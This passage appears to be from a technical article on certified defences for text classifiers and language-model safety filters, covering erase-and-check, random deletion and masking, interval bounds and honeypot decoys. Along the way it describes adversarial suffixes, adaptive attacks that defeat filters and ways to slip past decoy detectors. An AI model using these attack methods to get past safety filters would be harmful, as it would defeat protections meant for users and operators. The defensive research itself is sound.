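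With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check allowed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. With infusions of up to six tokens, DistilBERT allowed 119 of the 120 test prompts (99.2%). However, ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts after being asked for safe and useful ones, on subjects such as Halloween traditions and the life of Marie Curie. Harmless questions about poisons or computer security would be a harder test.

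Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee for harmless prompts under attack. They argue that a user has no reason to make a safe request look harmful and have it rejected. This argument is convincing when the same person writes the request and the added text. But an attacker who can comment on somebody else's page could get the whole page blocked by adding a few words that the filter flags.

Question answering has no label that deserves this kind of protection. In the paragraph that says Tesla moved to Prague, deleting the added sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago leads a model to answer "Prague", while deleting the real evidence may lead it to answer "Chicago". One of the shortened paragraphs is the original, but the program cannot tell which one. A filter avoids this problem because its designer has decided in advance to flag the whole input if any shortened version is flagged, however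 many others pass.

### Why a majority vote protects less

A defender who wants to protect every label equally could take a majority vote over the same shortened texts. Suppose that the attacker adds a suffix of k tokens and the program erases up to d. Of the d + 1 versions, k still contain some of the attacker's text, and in the worst case the filter gets all of them wrong. The other d + 1 − k versions contain only original text. They form a majority only if

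d + 1 − k > k,

which for whole numbers means that k is at most d/2. With d = 10 and five added tokens, six clean versions outvote five altered ones. A sixth added token reverses the majority.

Even this limit assumes that the filter is right about every clean version. For the clean versions of the bicycle advert to outvote five altered ones, the filter would have to flag all six, including "selling my", which is all that remains after five erasures. If the filter flags only s of the versions made from the unaltered message, voting cannot certify more than s − 1 added tokens. Kumar and colleagues calculated both limits for 50 harmful prompts. The best guarantee that voting could have given was well below that of erase-and-check.

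Later work has used votes over random parts of the text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random selection of the user's tokens many times and take the majority label. They report that this reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The attacker they describe can also insert and delete tokens, but their proof covers only substitutions because it compares texts position by position. Random deletion can certify robustness to additions too, with a different calculation.

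### When the addition changes the request

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) object that a guarantee against suffixes can be too strong. If a harmful request is followed by "Do not answer this", a reader might reasonably consider the whole message harmless. Erase-and-check easily covers a suffix of four words, and with no limit on d it would block every message that begins with a flagged one, however the message continued. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that an infinite certified radius can be misleading, because the guarantee may preserve a label that is no longer correct.

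Chen and colleagues also examined this problem for changes to existing words. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would make the prompt harmless. By this estimate, a prompt could withstand an average of 2.12 changed tokens before its correct label might change. One of their detectors, which had GPT-4o restore randomly hidden words before the check, had an average certified radius of 2.76. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even without the words that made it harmful. The estimate rests on their own annotations and does not apply directly to additions, which remove nothing. Still, the certificate seems to cover changes that could alter the correct label, as it did for Tramèr and colleagues' images of digits.

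The designer of a filter, unlike the designer of a question-answering system, can define the label "harmful" to mean "contains a harmful request" instead of "asks, on balance, for something harmful". Every text in an additive set contains the whole original, so under this definition no addition can make the label wrong. The definition also makes sense for security, because the language model behind the filter might ignore an added "Do not answer this" and comply with the request.

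Erasing text also makes the filter block some legitimate messages. If a forum member copies the bicycle advert and adds "this post breaks the rules, please remove it", the filter would block the report too. A smaller erase length reduces such mistakes, but the guarantee then covers only shorter additions. A forum could have a human moderator review blocked messages, but an automatic system has to accept more false alarms or weaker protection.

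### Faster versions without the proof

Kumar and colleagues also developed three methods that need less computation but do not provide the certificate. RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened texts. GreedyEC tries deleting each token, keeps the deletion that most increases the filter's score for "harmful", and repeats the process on the shorter text. It can therefore be used without knowing where the attacker put the addition. GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the filter's gradient to find weights that make the text look more harmful. After each step, it erases the tokens whose weights round to zero and checks the remaining text.

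They tested these methods on suffixes of up to 20 tokens, found by a gradient search against the DistilBERT filter. Without a defence, the longest suffixes got every harmful prompt past the filter.

| Method | Setting | Harmful prompts detected under attack | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | 30% of the shortened texts | over 90% | under 0.03 seconds |
| GreedyEC | nine rounds | over 94% | under 0.06 seconds |
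| GradEC | 100 rounds | 76% | under 0.4 seconds |

GreedyEC wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. RandEC cannot wrongly flag more than the full procedure does, because it checks only some of the texts that procedure checks.

RandEC detects more attacks than its sampling rate would suggest. With a 20-token suffix and an erase length of 20, only one of the shortened texts is the original prompt, and the sample includes it about 30% of the time. The detection rate was above 90%, so the filter usually recognised the request even when part of the suffix remained. Losing a few tokens from the end was apparently often enough to make these suffixes fail. An attacker who knew about RandEC could look for a suffix that still works after losing some of its tokens. The defender could then count on detecting only about 30% of such messages, and the attacker could send the message again.

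A developer can also train a model to answer as if the added material were absent, as in *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), which covers instructions hidden in images, video and sound. In one example, somebody had appended a spoken instruction to a recording, and the trained model still identified the footsteps the user had asked about. This method provides no certificate either.

### Attackers who know the defence

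Kumar and colleagues designed their suffixes to fool the filter alone, without the erasing step. Chen and colleagues showed that other defences can fail when the attacker targets the complete system. They put a filter that rejects improbable text in front of the Vicuna-7B chat model. The system refused 98% of harmful requests when the attacker had searched for suffixes without access to the filter, but none when the attacker searched against the complete system. Refusal rates for most of the other non-random defences they tested also fell to nearly 0%. They did not test erase-and-check, RandEC, GreedyEC or GradEC, so their results don't show how much such an attack would weaken the three faster methods.

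Knowing how the full erase-and-check procedure works does not help an attacker who stays within the permitted additions. But an attacker can use that knowledge to avoid the guarantee, by using a longer addition, changing the original words or finding a harmful request that the filter misses. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public comparison of attacks and defences, erase-and-check appeared to be the most solid of the defences tested, though one attack had some success against every model. Such successes do not contradict the proof, which covers only requests that the filter flags and additions within the erase length. The benchmark's attackers did not adapt to the defences, so stronger attacks may exist.

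In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) studied attacks that contain no separate added text to erase. They tested 100 prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts included role-play and invented scenarios in which the harmful purpose runs through the whole text. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without a defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The result was the same whether the program erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

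The averages include both a fall in attack success from 56% to 43% on Granite 4.1 and a rise from 0% to 11% on a DeepSeek model. A filter that can only block messages should not make a model comply more often, so the increase may come from random variation or from how the team implemented the defence. Another reason to suspect the implementation is that 91 attacks succeeded among the 283 test records in which every shortened version counted as unsafe. Erase-and-check as Kumar and colleagues define it would have blocked all 283. The study supports the general point that erasing cannot recover an original that never existed separately, but its exact figures are doubtful.

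### Decoys for universal triggers

An attacker who wants a universal trigger has to search for it on the classifier or a similar model, so a defender can try to influence what the search finds. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) plant artificial weaknesses in a classifier as bait, which security engineers call a honeypot.

Their program, DARCY, chooses decoy words for each label. To protect the label "positive", it might use "queen gambit". It adds these words to some negative reviews, labels them as positive and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary reviews. The classifier learns to label any review containing "queen gambit" as positive, so an attacker who searches for a phrase with this effect will tend to find the decoy or something close to it. A second network, the detector, examines the classifier's last layer for signs of a decoy. Le and colleagues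 use a network instead of looking for the exact words because the attacker may find only a similar word.

DARCY avoids decoys that the classifier already associates strongly with another label, since it would be hard to teach a classifier that "awful" means positive. Decoys for one label must also be close together in the word-vector space and far from those for other labels, so that they interfere less with ordinary predictions.

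Against attackers who did not know about the decoys, detection was nearly perfect in most tests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary texts on average. Le and colleagues then gave the attackers more knowledge and better methods. Some attackers ignored the 20 most promising words at each step of the search, because a decoy was likely to be among them. On a BERT classifier for film reviews, the detector caught 1.6% of these attacks with one decoy per label and 89.4% with five. Across four datasets and two kinds of classifier, the detector with five decoys per label caught between 85% and 100% of the attacks, with false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 9.3%.

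A simpler defence sometimes did as well or better. The defender can run the trigger search on the classifier and train a detector on the triggers it finds. On another collection of film reviews, this detector caught 95.2% of the same attacks on BERT, compared with 85.3% for DARCY with five decoys.

Attackers who knew that decoys existed could search for several triggers, assume that these were decoys and train their own copy of the detector to avoid them. This reduced detection almost to zero with one decoy per label, but detection stayed above 98% with ten or more. When the attackers had the real detector and could include it in their search, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of decoys. A decoy that escapes detection is also a ready-made universal trigger, because the defender has trained the classifier to respond to it. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) later described universal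 triggers designed to get past the detector.

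## Guarantees from random edits and from bounding the network

Erase-and-check protects only one label, and it becomes too slow when the attacker can scatter words through a text. Other certificates can protect any label, but researchers developed most of them for word substitutions. These rely on either limits on the network's output or votes over randomly altered copies of the text. In their original form, both approaches fail if the attacker adds a single word, but voting works if the program deletes words from the copies instead of hiding them.

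### Limits on the network's output

A substitution ball contains too many texts to check one by one. Interval bound propagation avoids this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Jia and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify robustness to word substitutions, as did a separate team that included Po-Sen Huang.

For each position in the text, the program finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the embeddings of the permitted words. These ranges form a box that contains all of those embeddings. The program then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that the network could produce.

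Suppose each embedding is a single number, and the network scores a two-word text as 4a − b, where a is the number for the first word and b the number for the second. A score above zero means "positive". If a can lie anywhere from 1 to 2 and b anywhere from 0 to 3, the lowest possible score is 4 × 1 − 3 = 1. The network therefore labels every permitted text positive, and the program has proved this without trying any of them.

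This method is imprecise because it tracks the range of each number but not how the numbers are related. Suppose two numbers are always equal and lie between 1 and 2. If a later layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the method computes a range from −1 to 1. Such overestimates grow from layer to layer, and the final range may include wrong answers that no permitted text can produce.

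*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, ranks interval bounds among the loosest and least computationally demanding of the methods it compares. Finding the exact limits is NP-complete, so it is impractical for networks of ordinary size. Developers can compensate for loose bounds by training the network to keep its ranges narrow, as Jia and colleagues did for the model on which they certified 74.2% of film reviews.

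In a small side experiment, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to read between three and ten words and decide whether the first and last were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary, but could not change the number of words. After training on 4,000 examples, the model had a certificate for all 1,000 test examples. Interval bounds can therefore handle freely chosen words, at least when the network can safely ignore them. The middle words never affect the correct answer in this task, but they often do in a film review.

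### Votes over partly hidden texts

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text-CRS* that interval bounds and similar methods rarely give useful limits for large pretrained models such as BERT. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it does not use the network's internals. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and chooses the label with the most votes. The certificate depends only on the vote shares and on how the method alters the copies.

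RanMASK, a method from 2023, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy. The calculation is simpler if the program hides each word independently with probability p. Let μ be the share of copies of the original text that the classifier labels "positive", and suppose that the attacker replaces r words. With probability p^r, the program hides all r of them, and the copy then looks exactly like a copy of the original. At worst, the classifier changes its answer on all the other copies. The altered text therefore still has a "positive" share of at least

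μ − (1 − p^r) = μ − 1 + p^r.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the score for "positive" after one word is replaced is at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.85, so "positive" is still the top label by a wide margin.

### One word at the front

If the attacker puts "honestly" in front of a 30-word review instead of replacing a word, every word of the review moves one place later. If the original is padded with an empty position at the end to make the lengths equal, the two texts differ in up to 31 positions.

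The copies are certain to look the same only if the program hides all 31 positions, which happens with probability 0.9³¹, or about 4%. The formula then gives 0.95 − 1 + 0.04, which is below zero and guarantees nothing. Interval bounds have the same problem as the word mixtures used in adversarial training, because both treat each position separately. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) therefore note in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids any certificate for substitutions.

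### Following an LSTM word by word

Interval bounds can handle some insertions in an LSTM, which updates a list of numbers called its state after each word it reads. ARC, a 2021 method from Zhang and colleagues, who also developed A3T, tracks the states that an attacker could cause.

Suppose that the attacker may duplicate words, but each word only once. For every number of words i and every number of duplications j, the program stores one box containing all the states the LSTM could have reached after i original words and j duplications. There are only two ways to get there:

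- The LSTM had read i − 1 words with j duplications, and then reads word i once.
- The LSTM had read i − 1 words with j − 1 duplications, and then reads word i twice.

The program uses the boxes it has stored for these two cases to build a new box that covers both results. This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing solutions to smaller ones. A 20-word sentence with up to ten duplicated words has 616,666 versions, but the program needs at most 21 × 11 = 231 boxes. The new word no longer misaligns the texts, because the program matches them by how many original words the LSTM has read instead of by position.

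The saving comes with looser bounds, because a box that covers several cases also covers many states that no real text produces. Huang and colleagues, who later developed the deletion method RS-Del, describe ARC as feasible only for small sets of rules. If the attacker could insert any word, the boxes would usually be too wide to prove anything. ARC also works only for LSTMs. A transformer relates all the words to one another, so an added word can affect how it represents the words before it as well as those after it. It also has no single running state to store.

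### Deleting words at random

RS-Del takes a vote, as RanMASK does, but it deletes words instead of hiding them. Hiding a word leaves a marker in its place, so the words after an insertion stay shifted from their original positions, whereas deleting the attacker's words puts the rest of the text back as it was.

Suppose that the program deletes each token independently with probability p, and that the classifier gives the right label to a share μ of the shortened copies of the original. The attacker adds r tokens, anywhere in the text. The proof then takes three steps:

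1. The program deletes all r added tokens with probability p^r.
2. Whether it does so has no effect on which original tokens it deletes. When the added tokens are gone, the remaining text is therefore distributed exactly like a shortened copy of the original, and the classifier gives the right label with probability μ.
3. At worst, the classifier is wrong on every copy in which an added token survives. The right label still gets a share of at least p^r · μ.

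For the review that begins with "honestly", this gives 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The result would be the same if the word came in the middle or at the end.

If the attacker adds tokens that do not occur in the original, this is the best bound one can prove from the vote share alone. Copies that contain a new token never arise from the original text, so a classifier could be wrong on all of them and still have the same μ.

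For r substitutions, the bound is μ − 1 + p^r, the same as with hidden words. It is lower than the bound for insertions because the attacker has removed original words as well as added new ones. The votes for the right label may have come mainly from copies that contained the removed words.

Huang and colleagues derive both results from one formula. If turning the altered text back into the original takes d deletions, i insertions and s substitutions, the right label keeps a share of at least

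p^(d − i) · (μ − 1 + p^(s + i)).

Undoing an attacker's r additions takes r deletions, so d = r and the formula reduces to p^r · μ. For r substitutions and no other edits, s = r and the formula gives μ − 1 + p^r. Huang and colleagues also show that, among all combinations of r edits, r substitutions are the worst case, so a certificate for five substitutions covers any five edits.

### How the threshold affects the radius

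A spam filter could block a message even if only 1% of its shortened copies look like spam, instead of requiring a majority. The table shows how many edits the certificate then covers if p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95.

| Share of votes needed | Tokens added | Tokens substituted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 1% | 43 | 26 |
| Close to zero | No limit | 28 |

With a 50% threshold, six additions leave a share of at least 0.95 × 0.9⁶ = 0.505, and a seventh lowers the bound to 0.454. Lowering the threshold helps much more against additions than against substitutions, because the bound for additions, p^r · μ, shrinks with each added token but never reaches zero. The bound for substitutions falls below zero at the 29th token, so no threshold can extend the guarantee that far. At the lowest threshold, a single vote is enough to decide the label. Erase-and-check uses the same rule but tries every permitted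 deletion instead of a random sample.

With a low threshold, the filter raises more false alarms, as erase-and-check does, and needs many more samples. The proof covers the exact vote share, but in practice the filter has to estimate it from samples. After 43 additions, the spam label might have a true share of only 1.02%. If the filter draws 1,000 copies, it would get about ten votes for spam on average, but by chance it will often get fewer and let the message through.

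The defender has to estimate μ as well, because removing words from a 200-word text can leave 2²⁰⁰ different combinations. Huang and colleagues draw thousands of random copies and calculate a lower limit for μ that is correct with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%.

### Clean texts and received texts

The summary table in the RS-Del paper labels each formula with the edits that turn the altered text back into the original, so the formula for an attacker who adds tokens is in the row for deletions. That formula gives a radius of 6 at the 50% threshold. A reader who used the row for insertions by mistake would get 21, but the guaranteed share after 21 additions is only about 10%.

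The radius of 21 is correct in another situation. Suppose that the defender receives a text that may already contain additions, and that 95% of its shortened copies get the same label. If the attacker added r tokens, the original text has a share for this label of at least

1 − (1 − μ) / p^r.

This follows from the first bound. The other labels have only 1 − μ = 5% of the votes on the received text, and their share on the original is at most 1/p^r times as large. With r = 21, the winning label keeps at least 54% of the votes on the original, so the additions cannot have changed the decision. CERT-ED counts edits in this direction, from an unknown original to the text the defender received.

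The radius for additions to a clean text is 6. The larger radius is useful for checking an incoming message, but the attacker may be able to prevent such a clear vote. The two radii are the same when the attacker may use any mixture of edits, because undoing an insertion into the clean text means deleting from the incoming message, and both kinds of edit are covered. Both papers report radii for such mixtures in their main experiments.

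### Long files and short reviews

The deletion rate limits the radius, so a defender who wants a larger radius has to classify from less text. Even if the classifier is right on every shortened copy, a majority of the votes is certain only while p^r is at least 0.5, where p is the deletion rate and r is the number of edits. This allows six edits when the program deletes 90% of the tokens, and 68 when it deletes 99%.

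Huang and colleagues first tested RS-Del on detecting malicious Windows programs, with bytes as the tokens and MalConv, a widely used neural network, as the detector. On one of their two collections, deleting 99.5% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median file was certified against up to 137 byte edits, one below the maximum possible at that deletion rate. Deleting 99.9% raised that median to 688 edits but reduced accuracy to 83.7%. On the other collection, deleting only 99% reduced accuracy to 86.9%.

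The program can delete 99.5% of a file's bytes because the files are long. On the first collection, 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the median file, which suggests a length of roughly 250,000 bytes, so more than 1,000 bytes would remain after deletion. Huang and colleagues also lowered the threshold for the malicious label, which raised that label's median radius to as much as 582 bytes without changing accuracy.

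Texts are much shorter. Deleting 90% of a 38-word news summary leaves about four words. CERT-ED extends RS-Del to tasks with more than two labels and applies it to five collections of English text. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on shortened texts and compared CERT-ED with RanMASK. They tried three deletion or masking rates and highlighted the best for each collection. They used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the radius. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the median certified radius in words.

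| Collection | Average length | Ordinary model | RanMASK accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | RanMASK radius | CERT-ED radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 words | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
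| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 words | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

RanMASK's radius counts only replaced words, while CERT-ED's counts any mixture of added, deleted and replaced words, so CERT-ED gives a broader guarantee with little or no loss of accuracy. But six or eight edits would not cover a distractor sentence of ordinary length, and the guarantee for film reviews covers only two.

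A higher deletion rate increases the radius on some collections but not on others. With 99% of the words deleted, the median spam message was certified against 25 edits, although accuracy fell to 84.2%. For film reviews, the same rate gave a radius of 6 and an accuracy of 68.0%, where guessing would give 50%. On AG-News, accuracy fell to 25.1%, no better than guessing among its four topics. Evidence of spam tends to appear throughout a message, while a review's verdict may depend on a few words that the program is likely to delete.

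It is also doubtful that a larger radius would be desirable for reviews, because changing a few words can reverse a review's meaning. The RS-Del paper gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate for one edit to that sentence would require all three to get the same label, so at least one label would be wrong.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the models directly, allowing up to ten minutes for each text. One attack, BAE-I, inserts words that a language model suggests. On film reviews, it reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.1%. Under the same attack, CERT-ED's accuracy was 71.1% and RanMASK's was 81.9%, even though RanMASK has no guarantee against insertions. But RanMASK takes about three times as long as CERT-ED to classify a text, so the attacker could try fewer changes in the time allowed. Most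 BAE-I attacks on RanMASK ran out of time, and Huang and colleagues counted these as failures, so RanMASK's higher score may partly reflect its slowness.

A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others, since deleting 90% of the words leaves four in a short news summary and almost forty in a SatNews article. AdaptDel, published by some of the same researchers in 2025, therefore lets the rate vary with the input and extends the proof to cover varying rates.

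### Shuffling the words and adding noise

Text-CRS handles insertions differently. It keeps every text at a fixed length, so an added word pushes the last word off the end. Zhang and colleagues divide this change into two steps, in which the new word first replaces the last word and then moves to where it was inserted, shifting the words after it along by one.

To handle both parts, the program shuffles all the words in each random copy and adds random noise to their embeddings. The vote shares then give two limits, one on how far the words may move in total and one on the distance between the embedding of the new word and that of the word it replaced. The certificate covers an insertion only if it stays within both limits.

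Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 500 texts each from news articles, Amazon product reviews and film reviews. With a low level of noise, BERT correctly classified 93.6% of the news articles, 94.4% of the product reviews and 90.8% of the film reviews with a certificate against insertion. The figures for an LSTM were 88.6%, 85.2% and 82.2%. These percentages seem to count a text as certified however small the limits are, because certified accuracy fell as the required distance grew.

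It is also hard to tell which word insertions the distance limit covers. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, at a limit of 2, BERT could withstand about 53% of random insertions when the new word came from the five with the closest embeddings, and about 11% when it came from the fifty closest. An attacker who can insert any word can also choose one with a more distant embedding.

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues found that Text-CRS could not certify even one arbitrary insertion in any text of more than two words. In a text that fills all 40 positions, adding a word at the front moves 39 other words one place each and moves the new word 39 places from the end. The total is 78 places, but the limit on movement can never exceed 40, even if every copy gets the same label. The limit on the distance between words is also too small, because the largest distances that Zhang and colleagues could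 certify were smaller than the distance between the two most dissimilar words.

Both papers can be right because they allow the attacker different edits. By the same arithmetic, a word added in the second half of the text could stay within the limit on movement, and the certificate would cover it if its embedding were close enough. The additions covered this way form a much smaller set than the insertion and infusion sets.

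Text-CRS did better in tests against actual attacks. Zhang and colleagues collected texts in which inserted synonyms had fooled an ordinary model, and their smoothed models gave a correct, certified label to an average of 79.3% of them. For insertions chosen by a language model, the figure was 77.1%. These attacks targeted the ordinary model, so the smoothed models might do worse against attacks aimed at them.

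### The strongest bound that the votes allow

Each new way of altering the copies needs its own proof, and some proofs give smaller radii than necessary. Chen and colleagues developed a general method for finding the largest guarantee that the vote share can support. They treat this search as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the right items to fill a bag to a given weight.

Suppose that a filter hides each word with probability 0.9 and calls 95% of the copies of a message harmful. The attacker replaces two words. The copies fall into two groups:

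- In 19% of the copies of the original, at least one of the two original words is visible. These copies never arise from the altered message.
- In the other 81%, both words are hidden. These copies are equally common for both messages.

In the worst case, as many of the filter's votes as possible come from the first group, where they are useless against the altered message. That group accounts for 19 of the 95 percentage points. The other 76 must come from the second group, so the filter still calls at least 76% of the altered copies harmful. The formula for hidden words gives the same result, 0.95 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.76.

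In the knapsack version, each possible copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original message and whose value is its probability under the altered one. The program fills the bag to a weight of 95% with as little value as possible, starting with the items that have the least value for their weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a given way of making copies, no method can guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier than its vote share.

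They also studied a filter that replaces words at random instead of hiding them. This gives at least as large a guarantee, because a random replacement sometimes restores the original word. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, however, this rarely happens, so the advantage almost disappears.

A GPT-4o filter with random replacements had an average certified radius of 2.02 substitutions on harmful requests from AdvBench. Chen and colleagues also used 20-token suffixes to attack chat models protected by random edits. Llama-3-8B with random replacements still refused 82% of the requests. The researchers think the randomness makes it hard for the attacker to find a suffix that works, even though many probably exist. They do not take the result as a sign of real robustness, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means.

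For suffixes, they report an average radius of 6.41 with a Llama-3-8B filter. The radius counts token substitutions within a padded region of fixed length, not the length of a suffix that the filter can withstand. The calculation compares two texts of equal length, but a real suffix makes the message longer. The certificate therefore applies only if the filter adds the same padding to every message and the suffix replaces some of it. Because 6.41 is an average, some requests have a smaller radius.

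A guarantee against suffixes of up to six tokens must hold for every length from one to six, because the attacker chooses the length. The random-deletion bound does so automatically, since p^r · μ is larger for smaller r. A calculation for six tokens alone provides this guarantee only if it is accompanied by evidence that shorter suffixes are no more dangerous.
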